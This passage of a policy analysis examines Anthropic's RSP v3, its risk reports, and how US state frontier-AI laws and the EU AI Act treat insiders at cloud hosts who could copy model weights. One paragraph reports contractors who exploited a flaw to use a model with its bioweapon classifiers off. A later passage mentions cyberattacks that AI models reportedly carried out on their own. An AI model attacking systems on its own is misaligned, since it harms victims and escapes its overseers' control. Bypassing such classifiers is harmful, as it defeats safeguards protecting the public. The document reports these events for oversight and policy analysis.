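### Version 3 and the risk reports

Anthropic replaced the policy three months after the exchange with Habryka, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. The main parts of the new policy are recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. The ASL levels, which organised the old policy, have their own heading only in an appendix.

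The new structure matters for Habryka's complaint because he was testing whether Anthropic had kept a conditional promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's own announcement, says that under the original policy, Anthropic should introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights, if a model passed a certain capability level. Under version 3, Anthropic mainly reports how large it thinks the risks are. An outsider can dispute that judgment but can't easily show that Anthropic has broken a promise.

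*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives two of Anthropic's reasons for the change. Anthropic feared falling behind less careful developers if it alone slowed down to add safeguards. It also thought the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, since that could require very costly measures or even a pause.

Karnofsky led the rewrite. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been pushing for it for about a year, so he had already started when he answered Habryka. He had told Habryka that the dispute added to his doubts about putting so much detail into the policy. He favoured undoing some of the old requirements, which he felt were distorting Anthropic's safety work.

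The new policy appears to be stricter about insiders. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed blog review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, ASL-3 measures still apply to Anthropic's models, and the company's security must now protect against insider threats. Anthropic also recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's fourth security level.

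That recommendation presumably refers to the developer's chief executive. A rule that stopped Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, from taking the weights wouldn't necessarily stop Amazon's, Andy Jassy, because they control different staff and machines. The recommendation would protect against both only if the industry applied it to every company that holds a copy of the weights.

Anthropic's summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3 list changes to its thresholds for AI research and for chemical and biological weapons, among others, but none to its treatment of insiders or hosts. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and has the same main parts as version 3.0.

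Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on its policy, request an outside review of a risk report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. A reviewer with enough access could ask how Anthropic vets AWS, which customers and commenters can't do.

Anthropic now describes its weight security mainly in its risk reports. The first one under version 3, Anthropic's *Risk Report*, has an appendix on the subject with an overview and a list of notable controls. The appendix takes up about two of the report's more than 100 pages, which leaves little room to explain the arrangements at three hosts as well as at Anthropic.

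The August 2026 edition changed that appendix. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on a security blog, attributes many of the edition's changes, including this one, to the models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also notes that offensive hacking is not one of the four threats the RSP covers, and that the policy sets no threshold for it.

This weakens Anthropic's original reason for excluding sophisticated insiders. In 2025 it reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people having an unguarded model, so theft by a few employees added little risk. But one criminal group could do serious damage with a model that is very good at hacking, and one engineer at Anthropic or a host could supply that group by selling it a copy.

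People who work for Anthropic's suppliers have already misused access to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident from the same risk report. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers help produce training data, exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological misuse.

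Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or reached customers' data. The contractors used the models without permission, which is a lesser breach than copying a model, and they didn't work for a cloud host. But they were outsiders whose legitimate jobs gave them a way to reach the models, and Anthropic's monitoring apparently didn't detect them before the tip.

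### OpenAI and its partner clouds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP, also requires stronger security controls for models with more dangerous capabilities. Habryka's argument would be harder to make about OpenAI and Microsoft, because Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models. An Amazon executive who secretly ordered a copy of Claude's weights for Amazon's researchers would be stealing them, but a Microsoft executive who gave a similar order about an OpenAI model might be exercising a right, depending on terms the companies have not published. A promise to stop corporate espionage would therefore cover less of what Microsoft could do with OpenAI's models than of what Amazon could do with Claude.

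Amazon has no published licence of that breadth to OpenAI's models. OpenAI does address AWS's staff when it describes zero operator access on Bedrock, but it presents this as a property of Amazon's system and mentions only customers' data. Anthropic's 2025 report is less specific about the hosts but addresses weights more directly, since it requires partners to have controls equivalent to Anthropic's own as part of a standard for protecting weights.

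## What disclosure laws require about host staff

Anthropic and OpenAI can revise the security commitments they wrote themselves, but not the laws on advanced AI that California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted, all of which deal with the security of model weights. These laws could in principle bring out facts that the companies have not published, such as how many of a host's staff can reach a developer's weights, how the host vets those staff and whether it logs what they do.

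California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws with almost identical clauses on model weights. The three states worked from the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but many of its duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

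### Who has to comply

The state laws apply to a "frontier developer". SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as someone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Most of the duties relevant here apply only to large developers, whose revenue was above $500 million in the previous year.

A host has no duties under these laws for running another company's model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may well be frontier developers because of the models they train themselves, but then their duties cover only those models. Amazon, for example, might have to publish how it protects its own models' weights but not Claude's. Owning part of a developer doesn't create such duties either. The laws count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share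 a parent company with it.

A host that fine-tunes a licensed model is harder to classify. California and New York count the computing power that the person training the model has used or intends to use, so a Microsoft team that fine-tuned an OpenAI model would probably fall far below the threshold. Illinois's definition does not specify who must have used the computing power, and its threshold includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Someone could therefore argue that Microsoft had become a frontier developer of the altered model.

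In the European Union, the AI Act binds the provider of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which has a Safety and Security chapter for the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, and a provider may show that it complies with the Act in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code, according to Arab 48's news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Google and Microsoft presumably signed as providers of their own models, so their signatures would not commit them to anything as hosts of Claude.

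### Which weights the laws protect

Each state requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document about how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover the security of "unreleased model weights", but none of the three laws defines "unreleased".

The word "unreleased" could refer to models that are not yet on sale. A developer could then stop describing how it protects a model's weights once the model launches, which is about when a host that sells the model needs a working copy. The word could also refer to weights that the developer has not published for download, in which case the weights of every Claude model on Bedrock are still unreleased. The second reading fits the wording better, because legislators used a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to others. But they also required developers to publish a model's "release date", which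 presumably means the day it goes on sale, so a developer could argue for the first reading.

The laws' rules on reporting incidents, however, apply to the weights of any frontier model, whether or not it is on sale.

The EU rules are also broader. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, has said they cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48. Under the Code, signatories protect a model's weights until they have published them for download or securely deleted them, so this covers the copies on a host's servers.

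### Whether host staff count as insiders

Under the state laws, a framework has to describe protection against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That wording covers a Bedrock engineer whether the engineer counts as internal or external, so the dispute between Habryka and Anthropic over the word "insider" mostly doesn't affect what the laws require.

Anthropic doesn't necessarily have to mention her, though. California and Illinois ask how a developer "approaches" the subject, so a sentence saying that cloud partners apply equivalent controls might be enough. New York requires a description "in detail", which gives its officials more reason to object to a vague one. Developers also have to follow their own frameworks. If Anthropic wrote that its partners log every access to the weights, and AWS didn't log them all, California's attorney general could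 seek a penalty of up to $1 million from Anthropic but nothing from AWS. Developers therefore have a reason to check their partners' controls before describing them, and to describe them loosely.

The word "unauthorized" excludes anything a contract permits. If Microsoft's licence allows one of its teams to copy and alter an OpenAI model, OpenAI's framework doesn't need to cover those actions.

The EU Code has more specific measures, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, and run background checks on "employees and contractors" with access. They must prevent unauthorised copying of weights to devices they don't manage, restrict entry to data centres to the people who need it, and have the sites inspected regularly for unauthorised people and devices.

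"Contractors" could include a host's staff, but next to "employees" it more naturally means people the developer hires temporarily. The rule on data centres more clearly extends to hosts, because Anthropic can follow it in a host's buildings only by getting the host to follow it.

Illinois may come closest to an outside check. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and assesses its internal controls, including how "its employees, and its contractors" carry them out. An auditor who counted AWS as a contractor could ask Anthropic for its hosting contract and any reports it gets from AWS. But Anthropic could only provide logs it has, and the act doesn't require AWS to let the auditor in. California legislators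 considered requiring a similar audit from 2030 but dropped it from the final bill, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

### A host engineer copies a deployed model

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an engineer who works on Bedrock copies the weights of a Claude model already on sale. AWS finds out on 3 March and tells Anthropic on 8 March, and the theft has hurt nobody by then.

California, New York and Illinois require developers such as Anthropic to report a "critical safety incident", but unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

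Anthropic would have trouble fitting the theft under any other part of the definition of a critical safety incident. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which includes the loss of more than $1 billion in property. Claude's weights might be worth that much, and the laws count intangible property. But the loss has to come from something the model does, such as carrying out a theft without meaningful human oversight, and here a person stole the model. The states also have a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it applies only to critical safety incidents, and the theft isn't one until somebody gets hurt.

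New York's original RAISE Act might have covered unauthorised access by host staff. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unauthorised access to weights as reportable under that version if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The amended act uses the same narrow definition of a reportable event as California's law.

In the EU, Anthropic would probably have to report the theft to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, and under the Code they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it. The duty is uncertain because the Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights. Anthropic could argue that a copy nobody has used has caused no such harm, although signing the Code would make that argument harder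 to make.

Suppose the engineer then sells the copy, the buyer uses it in an attack that injures several people, and Anthropic learns on 10 June that the attacker was running its model.

| Rules | Must Anthropic report in March? | Must it report in June? | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Yes, by 25 June (15 days) | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes, by 13 June (72 hours) | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
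| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, by 13 June (72 hours) | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, by 13 March | It should already have reported | The AI Office |

If the attacker still threatened people's lives in June, the three states would also require Anthropic to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

These deadlines depend on what Anthropic knows, and it might never connect the attack with its model. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and in California from when it discovers the incident. None of the four sets of rules requires AWS to tell Anthropic about the engineer. If AWS had said nothing, Anthropic would have had nothing to report under any of them in March. Its contract with Amazon may require such a warning,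 but neither company has published that term.

A colleague of the engineer could report an incident herself, because all three states accept reports from the public. SB 53's whistleblower section protects her less well because she maintains servers for a host. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it bars frontier developers from silencing them about the developers' own dangerous activities or violations. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, would probably protect her if she told the authorities about a crime.

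California's whistleblower section counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to "damage to, or loss of, property", but the state's rules on what developers must report do not.

### What the public would learn

Even a reported theft might stay out of public view. The three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. They will publish yearly summaries that anonymise and combine the incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A reader might learn that someone stole a model's weights that year, but not whose model it was or that the thief worked for a host.

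Developers may also redact parts of their published frameworks to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic could easily cite security to withhold a list of the AWS roles that can reach Claude's weights, and with some justification, since a spy could use the list to choose whom to recruit.

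Illinois requires the developer to publish its auditor's report and a summary within 30 days, again with redactions. The copies sent to the state's emergency agency and attorney general are also redacted, so officials may see no more than the public does.

The only information New York requires about hosts is their ownership of developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large, privately held developers to tell the state who owns 5 percent or more of them. OpenAI would have to list Microsoft, which owns 24 percent, but if OpenAI were publicly traded, it would have to list only owners of at least 50 percent. Illinois has a similar rule. Neither state requires disclosure of what access an owner's employees have.

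On 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began, the European Commission sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety and security, including protection against "physical, human and AI-related risks". The human risks should include dishonest employees of the developer, and perhaps of its cloud host. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

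The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen later told reporters that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The article links the requests to cyberattacks that AI models had carried out on their own, so the questions may have covered host staff only briefly or not at all. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. The questions and answers are not public, and a request doesn't imply that a company has broken the law.

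The table sets out what each set of rules would make public about a host's staff who can reach a developer's weights.

| Rules | How many there are | How the host vets them | Whether the host logs their access |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nothing | Only what the developer puts in its framework | Only what the developer puts in its framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing | Possibly something, because the framework must be detailed | Possibly something, because the framework must be detailed |
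| Illinois SB 315 | Nothing | The auditor's findings, if the audit covers hosts and the developer doesn't redact them | The auditor's findings, on the same conditions |
| EU AI Act and Code | Nothing | At most a summary of the developer's security measures | At most a summary of the developer's security measures |

New York could require disclosure about host staff without a new law, because the RAISE Act allows the office that runs it to consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could ask each large developer how many people at its cloud hosts can access its model weights, and publish only the totals. A developer that didn't know would first have to ask Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
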